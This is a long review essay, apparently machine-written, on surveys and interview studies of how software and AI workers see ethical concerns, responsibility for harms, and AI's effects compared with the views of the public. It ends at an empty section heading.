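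People who gave their views to senior colleagues more often also tended to say that those views had influenced the product more often. The correlation was 0.585, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Olson and colleagues suggest that people whose managers ignore them may stop speaking up, which fits Hirschman's view that people speak up when they expect it to work. But someone who likes their employer might answer both questions favorably, and a single survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

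BCS members were less positive about their employers. When BCS asked how their organisation had supported them in raising and managing the issue, 41% of those who answered said it had given them no support, and 35% said they had received only informal support, such as a talk with a line manager. One member wrote that the message was "received, understood....and ignored", while another described an employer and its customers agreeing on controls to manage the problem.

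Among those without support, 13% said they had faced threats of dismissal or disciplinary action, or had left their roles. That may be only about 13 people. If only the roughly 250 members who had definitely faced an ethical challenge answered the question, about 100 of them had no support. BCS's results don't contradict the 79%, because a worker can solve a problem without the employer's help. One BCS member reported being "left to manage the issue myself".

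### Obligation and blame

Stack Overflow's survey is the most useful of these on how responsible developers feel, because the same developers answered several versions of the question. According to Computer Weekly, 79% thought they had an obligation to consider the ethical implications of their code, and only 6% thought they had none. But just under 20% thought the person who writes the code is responsible if someone uses it for an unethical purpose, while 57.5% chose the upper management of the organisation that uses it and 22% chose whoever came up with the idea.

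On AI, 48% said that the people creating it should take responsibility, and about a quarter thought a government regulator should. Someone could therefore quote 79% to show that developers accept responsibility, or 20% to show that they pass it on.

The two answers are compatible. A developer can think about consequences in advance with little effort and without accepting blame afterwards. Respondents to the question about blame also evidently had to pick one party, since the three shares add up to roughly 100%. They could not express Thompson's view that several people can each be responsible for the same outcome. A developer who thought management was mostly to blame and the programmer partly so would have had to choose management, and would look the same in the results as one who felt no responsibility.

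The Ipsos MORI survey has the same gap. In it, 80% of respondents said that companies have a responsibility to society to ensure that their technologies do no harm, which is a view about companies' responsibility rather than the respondents' own.

### What workers wanted from employers and government

In Ipsos MORI's survey, 45% of respondents thought the government regulated the technology sector too little. People early in their careers were the most likely to say so, but in nearly every industry, job and age group more people thought there was too little regulation than too much. This is some evidence that tech workers as a group don't oppose regulation, even if their chief executives do.

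Tech workers as a whole favoured regulation as the best way to make people consider the consequences of their work, while those in AI thought company policies would be more effective. The survey does not show why. AI workers may have trusted their employers, and had reason to if 93% of those who reported a concern really did get a satisfactory resolution. They may also have doubted that regulators understood AI, or have preferred rules that they could help to write.

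Workers mainly wanted time and practical help from their employers. Of all respondents, 78% wanted practical methods, workshops and resources, and 63% wanted more opportunities to assess the effects of their products, rising to 81% among those in AI. They ranked anticipating the consequences for people and society as the lowest priority in their work. When they thought about these consequences, they relied mostly on their own moral compass, talking to colleagues and searching the internet.

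Workers can easily say yes to more resources when the question mentions no trade-off. They might have answered differently if asked to choose between a workshop and an earlier release date. Olson and colleagues found a hint of this by asking respondents which factor counted most when their employer developed new features. High-quality standards, which included safety and accessibility, were chosen by 57%. Only 22 people chose meeting deadlines, but 14 of them said that this priority interfered with how teams considered ethical issues.

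Respondents to the Ipsos MORI survey most often named revenue and growth targets as the biggest barrier to considering consequences. These were chosen by 15% of all tech workers, 23% of those in AI, and 30% of people who had left a company over a harmful decision (about 16 of the 53). AI workers were also more likely than tech workers overall to blame their own or their colleagues' lack of interest (15% compared with 8%). So AI workers in 2019 seem to have included both the people keenest to assess harm and a fair number who weren't interested or whose colleagues weren't.

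In the 2023 survey, 82% of BCS members thought that the UK should require organisations to publish their policies on the ethical use of AI and other high-stakes technologies, and 81% thought it important for technologists to demonstrate their ethical credentials through recognised professional standards. BCS has an interest in the second result, since it awards professional qualifications in IT and recommends registration for everyone in a high-stakes IT role. Its members also chose to join a professional body, so they are likely to value one more than the average engineer does.

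### What a sample of 217 can show

Researchers often report a margin of error, which estimates how far a result might be from the truth because they asked only some of the people they wanted to know about. For the 57% in Olson and colleagues' survey, or 0.567 before rounding, the usual formula gives:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.567 × 0.433 / 217) ≈ 0.066

The margin of error is 6.6 percentage points either way, which gives a range from about 50% to 63%. If researchers drew many random samples of 217 practitioners and calculated this range for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share.

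Olson and colleagues recruited from a paid online panel rather than drawing a random sample. In the second of two rounds, they deliberately looked for women, people from the Global South, and people who are Black, Indigenous or of colour. This was reasonable, because most surveys of software engineers include few people from these groups, but it means the overall figure depends on the mix the researchers chose.

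Suppose, hypothetically, that 65% of one group and 50% of another see ethical issues in their employer's software. A sample with equal numbers from each would give 57.5%. If the first group made up only a tenth of the profession and the second made up the rest, the true figure would be 51.5%. The sample would overstate it by six points, nearly as much as the margin of error. Surveying ten times as many people in the same proportions would not reduce this error.

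The formula also assumes that everyone understood the question and answered it honestly. Respondents under confidentiality agreements may have said less than they knew. A large sample does not correct these problems. The margin of error for BCS's 19% is only about two points, because 1,304 people answered. But BCS has around 70,000 members worldwide, so probably only a small share of the UK members it invited replied, and members with something to report had more reason to reply.

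Olson and colleagues' comparisons between groups are weaker still. They report that women were more likely than men, and Black respondents more likely than white ones, to feel that their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues. Women were also more likely to share their views with senior colleagues. The researchers conclude that practitioners from marginalised groups are better able to handle ethical concerns, the opposite of what many people would expect.

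The sample can't support that conclusion, because gender, race and country overlap too much. More than half of the respondents were either white men from the Global North (62) or Black women from the Global South (61). If these two groups answer differently, the cause could be gender, race or where they live. The sample also has too few white women to isolate gender by comparing them with white men in the same countries. About 72 respondents, a third of the sample, were white, and all but about ten of them were men from the Global North.

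Olson and colleagues measured the overlap between race, nationality and country of residence. The associations were all above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that knowing one trait tells you the other. They think South Africa may explain much of the result, since 72 of their respondents were South African practitioners. They point to ubuntu, a philosophy widespread in sub-Saharan Africa that bases a person's identity on the community and on duties to others, and to South African corporate governance, which takes more account of employees and communities than American governance does.

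Both suggestions are plausible, but the survey measured neither. South African respondents might also be more polite about their employers. The results don't show that Black women at software companies in London feel more listened to than their white male colleagues. Finding out would require running the same survey with enough men and women of different races in each country.

### Staff at AI companies since 2025

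Ipsos MORI's figures for AI workers date from 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Many people who now build AI systems were doing other work then, and the systems were much less capable. The share of AI workers who say they have seen a potentially harmful decision may therefore no longer be 59%, and the newer surveys do not show whether it has changed.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. The figure comes from Movchan Agency, a communications agency. Unless the agency shows how it found its respondents and verified that they worked on AI, the figure should not count as an estimate of how AI workers in general behave.

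The wording would be a problem even with a perfect sample. The headline mentioned only safety, but the concern could be about safety, capability or accuracy, so the 82% would include someone who once said nothing about an exaggerated claim in a sales demonstration. Staying silent once was enough to be counted, although 54% said it had happened more than once. A worker who kept quiet in one meeting and complained to a manager after the next would be in both the 82% who had stayed silent and the 90% in the Ipsos MORI survey who had done something.

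Other recent surveys cover different topics or different people. University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, including some in industry, about what worries them most. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that their answers suggest they are not very concerned about that threat. The results help show what researchers think of AI as a technology, but a researcher can worry about AI and have no complaint about their employer, or the reverse. BCS has also published a newer survey on the professional registration of IT staff, but YouGov conducted it among more than 2,000 members of the public.

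The survey that comes closest to filling this gap is from AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative. It has invited employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models) to take part, including staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft AI. AIWI developed the questions with Coventry University and plans to publish a report. It tells employees that it will not compare or rank companies, which removes one motive for giving flattering answers about their employer. But employees who already worry about their company are probably the most willing to answer a whistleblowing organisation's questions, while those who worry most about confidentiality may not answer at all. The results could therefore be much more useful for understanding how staff raise concerns than for estimating how many staff have them.

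## Surveys comparing AI practitioners with the public

Three recent surveys asked people who work on AI and the public similar questions about AI's effects. In all three, the people who work on AI were more optimistic than the public, but how optimistic they were varied widely between surveys.

### How large the gap is

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 AI practitioners from universities and companies with 212 members of the public, using answers collected in 2025. Among practitioners, 46% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 83% of the public. Asked about the longer term, such as the next ten years, 51% of practitioners and 77% of the public expected a negative effect.

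Loakman and Lin describe both practitioner figures as "less than half", but one of them is 51%. The error hardly matters, because 51% of a sample of 76 is 39 people, only one more than half. The gap between practitioners and the public is much too wide to depend on a few people.

Recruitment is a bigger problem. Respondents came from university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in one another's surveys. People with strong feelings about AI had more reason to take part. About 30% of the public sample worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest. This is a hint that the gap has to do with working on AI rather than in technology generally, but the group included only about 64 people.

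*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years and 15% expected a negative one. Among US adults, 17% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one.

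The full results of University College London's survey of AI researchers are similar. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares the mid-2024 answers of 4,260 researchers around the world with a 2023 government survey of the UK public. It found that 9% of the researchers and 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

| Survey | Negative view | People who work on AI | Public |
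|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Pew Research Center | Bad for the US over 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| Loakman and Lin | Bad for society in the long term | 51% | 77% |
| Loakman and Lin | Bad for society now | 46% | 83% |

### Why Pew's experts look more optimistic

On the long-term question, Loakman and Lin's practitioners were 36 points more negative than Pew's experts, and their public respondents were 42 points more negative than Pew's. Because these gaps are similar, the main cause is probably something that affected both groups in a survey, such as the country, the wording or how researchers found respondents.

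Respondents' country probably has a limited effect on their views. Pew surveyed only people in the United States, while most of Loakman and Lin's respondents were in Europe. But O'Donovan and colleagues also had many European respondents, and the researchers they surveyed were about as optimistic as those in Pew's survey. Researchers in the UK did not differ much from the others on any major issue.

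The answer options could explain much of the difference between the two surveys' public samples. Pew let people say the effect would be equally positive and negative, or that they were not sure, and 49% of US adults chose one of these answers. Loakman and Lin used a five-point scale labelled only at the two ends, and about 13% of their public sample chose the midpoint. Some undecided people may have picked a number on the negative side.

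This explanation works less well for the people who build AI. In Pew's survey, 29% of experts answered "equally" or "not sure", while about 16% of Loakman and Lin's practitioners chose the middle of the scale. Even if the extra 13% of Pew's experts had all answered negatively, only 28% would have been negative, far short of 51%.

Opinion may also have become more negative between 2024 and 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, in which 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years (see the chart *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men*). That is only five points more than in 2024, when the question was about the country rather than society. Practitioners could have changed their minds faster, but the public's small shift makes time an unlikely explanation for most of the difference.

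That leaves recruitment as the most likely main cause. Pew's figures for the public are much more reliable than Loakman and Lin's, despite their criticism that Pew relies on a survey panel. Pew recruits that panel from randomly chosen home addresses and weights the answers to match the population. Its expert sample is weaker. Pew emailed authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences, including trade events where optimists may be common, and got answers from 12% of those on its list. Pew warns that these results represent only the experts who replied.

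### Companies, universities and gender

Many of Pew's "experts" do not build products. Two-thirds worked at a college or university, 21% (only about 210 people) worked at a private company, and 40% of the whole sample were students. The private employers could have been anything from a bank to a frontier AI company.

Experts at companies were somewhat more optimistic than those at universities: 63% of company experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of university experts. They differed more on whether US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, with 60% of university experts and 39% of company experts having little or no confidence that they would. Company staff may know of safeguards that outsiders can't see, or they may think well of the industry because it pays them. People who distrust companies may also prefer to work at universities.

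The experts' answers differed more by gender than by employer. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect, and about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the sample would have expected a positive effect. That is still far above the public's 17%, so the shortage of women in AI accounts for only a small part of the gap.

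### More agreement about harms than benefits

O'Donovan and colleagues showed the researchers they surveyed a list of possible harms taken from the survey of the UK public. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In Pew's surveys, 55% of both experts and US adults were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions, and 70% of experts and 66% of adults were this concerned about inaccurate information. The two groups differed much more about AI eliminating jobs, which concerned 56% of adults to this degree but only 25% of experts.

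The groups are further apart on benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the UK public. Loakman and Lin similarly found that 56% of the public they surveyed, but 21% of practitioners, thought AI brought no overall benefit in any of the listed areas.

An optimistic practitioner may therefore have noticed the harms and decided that the benefits are greater. In support of this, a 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public. This is evidence against the idea that AI practitioners stay quiet because they have never thought about harm, but weaker evidence about how they see their own products.

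Two-thirds of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Far fewer developers in Stack Overflow's 2018 survey blamed the programmer, but they could choose only one party to blame. "People who create AI systems" could also include executives, and most of the researchers worked at universities, so they could agree with the statement while thinking mainly of others.

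### Training on other people's work

Practitioners have a more direct interest than the public in what companies may train their models on. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data without explicit consent. Among practitioners, 31% were in favour and 64% against, compared with 4% and 90% of the public.

Loakman and Lin treat this as a question about copyrighted work. They suggest that practitioners may find it slow and expensive to get permission, or may expect to advance their careers by developing products faster. But the survey question did not mention copyright. Its examples were social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, so some respondents may have been thinking about their own privacy.

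O'Donovan and colleagues found much less disagreement about consent. In their survey, 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers said companies should need explicit permission from the creator. In an earlier poll, 37% of the UK public said so, but 25% did not know, compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding people who did not know, the shares are 49% for the public, 49% for university researchers and 45% for industry researchers.

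Respondents in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey could also choose a system that lets creators opt out. Loakman and Lin's question did not offer this option, so some people who would accept an opt-out may have answered no. Still, in both surveys, most AI practitioners wanted some limit on the data their field relies on. Only a quarter of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey would let companies train on anything publicly available.

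### Which values come first

An earlier study, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022), asked people to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. After excluding inattentive respondents, it had 516 people from a sample matched to the US population and 140 AI practitioners.

The public chose safety most often, at 76%, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners' choices were more spread out. They chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

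Jakesch and colleagues then asked how important some of these values were in specific cases, such as a clinic's system for predicting disease or a streaming company's film recommendations. On average, practitioners gave lower ratings than the public. After the researchers adjusted for personal background, practitioners rated even fairness slightly lower. Practitioners seem to rank fairness higher among the values than the public does, without thinking it matters more.

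The makeup of the practitioner sample explains some of these differences. About half of the practitioners (52%) leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public sample, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference over fairness. The practitioner sample also had fewer women and Black respondents, who tended to give higher ratings, which accounts for about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter. If such a call mainly attracts people who care about AI ethics, the lower ratings are more surprising.

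*From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of people who build AI agents, points out that the survey could not show how people reached their answers. An engineer might leave performance out of the top five because they assume nobody would release a system that didn't work. That engineer would look less concerned about performance than a member of the public who didn't make that assumption.

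Later surveys have not settled whether AI practitioners and the public still rank values differently. Surveys by Pew and by O'Donovan and colleagues covered concerns and harms, and found similar views in both groups on several of them. Pew found equal levels of concern about bias, but this does not contradict the earlier result, because two people can worry equally about bias and still disagree about whether fairness or safety should come first.

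### Politics and general values

*The high-tech elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) examined tech workers' values more broadly, using 2012 to 2020 data from the European Social Survey, a large survey of the general population. The respondents had not signed up for a study of technology ethics, so self-selection is less of a concern. Tech workers tended to value openness to change, individualism and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature), and put less weight on conservative values.

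Developers' values differed from those of people in other occupations, including tech workers who did not write software. These other tech workers had values similar to those of other professionals and managers. A developer and a product manager might therefore disagree about a feature partly because of their values, as well as their jobs. But Be'ery and Epstein measured general values, and a developer who cares about everyone's welfare might not object to a harmful product at work.

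For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed developers in the San Francisco Bay Area about their politics and work. Of these developers, 52% described themselves as left-leaning or liberal and 14% as right-leaning or conservative. Most said they would build a feature restricting certain freedoms. While 78% agreed that technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals, 64% agreed that it could strengthen democratic participation. More than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

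Political differences explained little of this. Roughly 80% of both liberals and conservatives reported ethical dilemmas, and 79% of liberals and 74% of conservatives thought their chief executive's beliefs influenced the company's products. Liberal views did not reliably lead to refusal either. Only 26% of the whole sample would refuse to build the restrictive feature or escalate the issue, so even if all of them were liberals, half of the liberals would still build it.

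The kind of employer seems to matter more. At small start-ups, 38% of developers thought their product had a net negative effect on society, compared with 11% at large companies. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that start-ups may work on riskier ideas, or that staff at large companies may be more cautious about admitting harm. The start-up group had only about 63 people, so the 38% figure is uncertain.

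All these results are correlations. People with liberal values may be drawn to software, or working in software may change their values. In Jakesch and colleagues' data, political leaning was linked to how people rated privacy and fairness. But all the factors the researchers measured, including the kind of AI system, together accounted for at most 15% of the variation in ratings of any value. To show that people's values explain their attitudes to their own work, researchers would need to compare people with different values who work on the same product, and preferably follow them over time.

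### Staying in a field one thinks is harmful

About half of the AI practitioners Loakman and Lin surveyed thought that AI was bad for society overall. Loakman and Lin did not ask them why they worked on it anyway, but suggest that such people may stay to steer AI towards better uses. Practitioners may also stay because they have no better option.

Many of the practitioners who think AI is harmful may not be contradicting themselves by working on it. About two-thirds of the people who originally answered as practitioners were academics, and an academic may study AI because it is harmful, much as a road safety researcher may think there are too many cars. Others may think that AI is harmful overall but that their own work is useful. For example, someone who develops AI for cancer screening has little reason to quit just because other people use AI to spread disinformation.

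The choice between the two readings matters more for people who doubt their own company's products. They can reasonably hope to steer a product only if they think they have some influence over it. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 81% of developers said that their chief executive's personal beliefs influenced product design a great deal or a fair amount. The developers could still have had some influence themselves, especially over details, but it is hard to steer a company towards a goal that its chief executive opposes.

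"No better option" is also too strong for many of these workers. An engineer whose visa depends on the job may have nowhere else to go, but others could find work outside AI if they accepted lower pay. Personal gain is a plausible reason to stay. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, but only 56% expected it to be good for the country. So at least one in five expected to gain from AI without expecting the country to gain, although many of them may have expected mixed effects rather than harm.

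An engineer may also stay for both reasons, wanting to make a product safer and to keep the salary, and may not know which matters more. Behavior over time would be better evidence than what people say when asked why they stay, because social desirability bias would probably lead too many of them to mention steering. Someone who stays to steer is likely to raise objections, look for roles with more say over decisions, and think about leaving if nothing changes. Someone who stays mainly for the pay or the visa has less reason to risk an argument, and is likely to leave when an equally good job comes up elsewhere.

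## Interviews on whom AI developers hold responsible

Developers in Stack Overflow's 2018 survey could blame only one party for unethical code. In interviews, people who build AI usually divide the blame. They tend to accept some responsibility, mainly for the technical work, and assign the rest to clients, managers, legislators, other teams, users or the data.

### Clients, managers and the law

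For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. They did the interviews before submitting the article in September 2019. The interviewees worked on systems such as government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Orr and Davis asked them to describe their projects from start to finish, how fairness and ethics came into the design, and what ethical problems they saw in the wider field. They left "ethics" undefined to hear what the interviewees meant by it.

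The interviewees saw themselves as go-betweens who turned the terms set by legislators, employers and clients into working software, which users then used in ways nobody could fully predict. "Clients" here include senior executives and the funders of academic research as well as paying customers. One private-sector practitioner said that the firm would advise its clients and would not break the law for them, but "ultimately, it's up to the client". A public-sector practitioner said that an organisation first asks whether something is legal, and that the ethical question is so nebulous that it is merely "nice to think about".

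Others trusted their employer's values without fully knowing what they were. One interviewee called their company "highly, highly ethical" and said its motto drove the operation, but could not remember what the acronyms in the motto stood for.

The go-between's account is incomplete, because the people with the power to decide often don't understand the software. According to another private-sector interviewee, executives tell data scientists to maximise profit or clicks and give them no moral guidance. The data scientists follow these instructions, and the company's advertisements end up getting excellent results on a neo-Nazi site, though the executives never asked for them to be placed there.

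### Other teams

Programmers usually split a large system into modules that people can use without knowing how they work inside. This makes large systems manageable, but *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) argues that it also teaches engineers to treat any harm outside their own module as someone else's concern.

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, all but one of them men, from companies, universities and open source projects on four continents. At least one interview must have taken place after Google dismissed the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020, because an engineer mentioned it. They asked the engineers what harms their systems might enable and whether dealing with those harms was part of their job. Nearly all of the engineers acknowledged that harms were possible but thought that someone else, usually outside their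 own team, should deal with them.

Engineers furthest from the final product most readily placed responsibility for harm on others. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer used the pipe for gun barrels. He said he did not know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

An engineer in the middle of the chain placed responsibility on people both before and after him. He had built a demonstration of machine translation from existing components, and he did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was an open source project. He also did not think he had to deal with biased translations. In his view, any engineer who used his work would know about bias, and the client who deployed the service had the final responsibility.

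A technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients worried about security flaws and chose customers with some care. But he was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, and he thought he should not talk to customers at all.

The same engineers could see harms in other settings. One said that when he told people he worked in AI, they asked whether he was getting people killed with drones. He wondered how far he was involved but felt he could not say it was untrue. The engineers' inattention to harm at work was therefore not simply a lack of imagination. Another interviewee said he did not spend time on it because nobody had told him to.

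### Users and the data

Some developers put most of the responsibility on whoever uses the product. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers did this regardless of how responsible they were themselves. They also thought of harm mainly as physical injury and ignored social and emotional effects, which leaves out most of the harm a chatbot or recommendation system could do.

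In more recent interviews, people blamed the data. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 44 people, 13 of whom took part both times. The researchers found participants through LinkedIn attendance lists for AI events and asked about topics drawn from news articles and tweets, such as job replacement and bias, so responsibility was one subject among many. About a third of the participants were data scientists or software engineers, and the rest included managers, researchers and people in other jobs around AI.

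The participants largely agreed that AI was already affecting society but found it hard to say who was responsible for the problems. Simon, who sold AI customer service tools, said in 2021 that people were building "bits on bits on bits on bits", so that nobody understood or was accountable for the whole. Others blamed the people who apply the technology, but participants most often blamed the data. In 2023 Simon said that a computer is only as biased as what people put into it.

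That may be correct about the cause, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. Data can make a system biased, but someone chose the data, decided whether to check it and trained a model on it. Manish, a developer, made much the same objection to his colleagues in 2023, saying that developers could not close their eyes and say "data in, data out".

### The developers themselves

Others shared Manish's view. In 2021, Divya, another developer, first said that responsibility did not necessarily lie with any specific group, but then said that only developers who knew the data pipeline could get rid of the bias. Anthis and colleagues found that other participants also held developers responsible, reasoning that only developers know how the system works.

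Orr and Davis heard a similar argument. One interviewee said that someone always tells practitioners what to do, but "not how to do it". Clients seldom understand the algorithms well enough to ask about accountability. Practitioners therefore make many decisions alone. One said that they often make trade-offs naively, based on their own experience, without understanding how these affect other people.

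For *The ethical agency of AI developers*, Griffin and colleagues conducted 40 interviews between February and October 2022. They asked whether developers could pause a project, or withdraw part of a system already in use, while someone investigated a possible harm. Of the 37 who were asked, 17 said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they could not. Seven developers also cited cases in which a developer had halted a project for ethical reasons.

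These answers suggest that developers are not generally powerless. But they are self-reports from people who had agreed to talk about ethics, and a developer who has never tried to stop a project may be wrong about what would happen if they did.

When the researchers asked 35 of the developers whether people in their role should have this authority, 16 said yes, but 18 thought developers should only be able to pass a concern upwards. They thought junior staff in particular should not withdraw a system on their own. This could be modesty about how much one engineer knows, or a way to avoid a difficult decision.

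Many of the ethical decisions the interviewees were already making looked technical. A data scientist described using separate metrics for safety and fairness, and deciding how much of each to have. Another interviewee said that no government will openly favour one group over another, so AI developers end up making the hard choices. By contrast, the participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues consistently said that other people and institutions were responsible for such trade-offs. One reason may be that many of them were managers or advisers, who can hand a trade-off to somebody else, whereas the person writing the code has to pick a number.

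### One hiring filter

Suppose a software vendor buys access to a general-purpose language model and builds a filter that scores job applications. An employer's recruiters read only the applications that score above a cut-off. The filter gives applicants with an employment gap three points fewer than equally good applicants without one, which harms many women who took time off to look after children. This example is invented, but the answers in the middle column resemble those in the interviews.

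| Person | What they could say is not their job | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher at the model company | Hiring, because the model has thousands of possible uses | Test how the model treats career gaps and publish the result |
| Engineer at the vendor | The model's biases, because another company trained it | Score pairs of applications that differ only in the gap |
| Data scientist at the vendor | The employer's past hiring decisions, which the filter learned from | Check those decisions for bias before using them |
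| Product manager at the vendor | The cut-off, because each employer sets its own | Limit the choice of cut-offs or delay the release |
| Head of recruitment at the employer | How the software works | Compare the results of applicants with and without gaps |
| Recruiter | Applications that the filter rejected | Read a sample of them |

Everyone in the table could be telling the truth. The harm also depends on both the three-point difference in scores and the cut-off. The vendor could find the difference but may not know the cut-off, while the employer knows only the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a cut-off that lets through 90% of applicants without a gap lets through about 84% of those with one. A stricter cut-off that lets through only 5% of applicants without a gap lets through 2.6% of those with one, or about half the rate.

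*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this problem in general terms. Companies don't share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, and may not realise that they have created one. Some risks arise only when technologies from several companies interact. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while the organisation that uses the AI remains primarily responsible. In this case, the employer would be primarily responsible, but the vendor would also have to answer for skipping a cheap test.

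Without good records, it may be impossible to work out afterwards where the fault began. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. Preventing the harm would be easier than assigning blame for it, because the engineer's paired applications would reveal the three points and the vendor could tell its customers.

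Widder and Nafus suggest ways to make this routine. Each company could add what it knows to the model card, a document that describes a model's uses and limits, before passing the model on. Customers could ask their suppliers for model cards, as buyers of physical goods often ask for similar documents. But people have to take the card seriously, and one interviewee's team had assigned the writing to a contractor.

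### Before and after ChatGPT

Two of the research teams interviewed people before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which could in principle show whether developers have come to accept more responsibility. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. It describes developers who felt morally ambivalent about their work and tried to do something about it. This counts against the idea that developers who pass responsibility to others don't care, but it doesn't show that developers changed their minds about who is responsible.

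Anthis and colleagues offer only hints of such a change. Simon emphasised the number of people involved when interviewed in 2021 and the data in 2023, but he could have held both views all along. More clearly, more participants struggled to keep up with the technology in 2023. Diana, a manager, said that a person's skills become "antiquated overnight". If so, it is now more believable, but also more worrying, when a developer says "I didn't know it could do that".

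These interviews all date from 2023 or earlier, so they offer little evidence about developers who now leave much of the coding to an AI assistant and could blame the assistant too.

### Excuse or accurate description

Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) argue in *Excuses, excuses* that the industry cannot morally justify treating developers as central to AI but marginal to its ethics. They reviewed earlier studies of developers in light of the problem of many hands. According to Devdiscourse's *'Problem of many hands' shields AI developers from blame*, they identify four excuses: that the developer did not intend the harmful use, could not have known about it, was following instructions, or could not have prevented something inevitable.

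Griffin, Green and Welie's replies are strongest where developers have some discretion. A developer who can foresee a misuse can often make it harder, and one following instructions may still choose the threshold. But the researchers also found that developers feel responsible for more than their narrow role. In their view, developers lack colleagues with whom to discuss ethical choices and workplaces that let them act on their conclusions. This finding is closer to a defence of developers than the paper's title suggests.

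The main evidence that developers describe their position accurately is how they talk about it. The translation engineer's remarks "felt like statements of fact" to Widder and Nafus. He had begun the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be much use to ethics research, which someone with a guilty conscience would be unlikely to do. But he could have been sincere and still wrong, because avoiding information is one of Bandura's forms of moral disengagement.

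Developers often seem wrong to conclude that they have no control just because they lack full control. One team that Widder and Nafus heard about supplied face detection tools and removed the parts that would have made it too easy to identify people. Anyone could still train a system to identify people, but it took more work. An engineer on another team watched videos of garment workers whom a client wanted to track, and saw that they worked from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, Erik blocked his company from taking on a government project to automate decisions about university scholarships.

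An excuse can be accurate and still describe a situation that somebody chose. Writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares OpenAI with Nike. OpenAI disavowed responsibility for the pay and conditions of people who filtered traumatic content, because a subcontractor employed them, and Nike at first said the same about sweatshops. Other companies did employ these workers, but only because OpenAI and Nike had arranged it that way. Similarly, a vendor with 10,000 customers may be unable to check what each does with its hiring filter, but it decided to sell to that many. The excuse is therefore worse coming from an executive who designed the arrangement than from an engineer hired into it.

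Interviewing people one at a time can't show how much of this is an excuse. Orr and Davis acknowledge that they spoke only to practitioners, not to the clients, policymakers and users whom those practitioners held responsible. Researchers could learn more by interviewing everyone who worked on one product, such as the hiring filter, and comparing their answers with records of who could see the test results and who could change the cut-off. If the engineer says the product manager decides, the product manager says the employer decides, and the employer says it relies on the vendor's engineers, at least one of them is wrong.

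Researchers could also ask developers whether they take credit for good uses of their models. A developer who says that hiring is too far downstream to be their concern should be equally reluctant to take credit when a hospital uses the same model to find tumours. If developers take credit for the hospital's results but deny responsibility for how job applicants are treated, distance from the user is not their real reason for denying it.

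The most direct test would be to remove the obstacles developers mention. A vendor could tell some of its engineering teams, chosen at random, which cut-offs customers use, and give them time and permission to test for bias. If those teams find and fix more problems than the others, ignorance and lack of authority were real obstacles. If they do no more than before and give a new reason, the old one was probably an excuse.

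## Interviews on what happens when an engineer raises a concern

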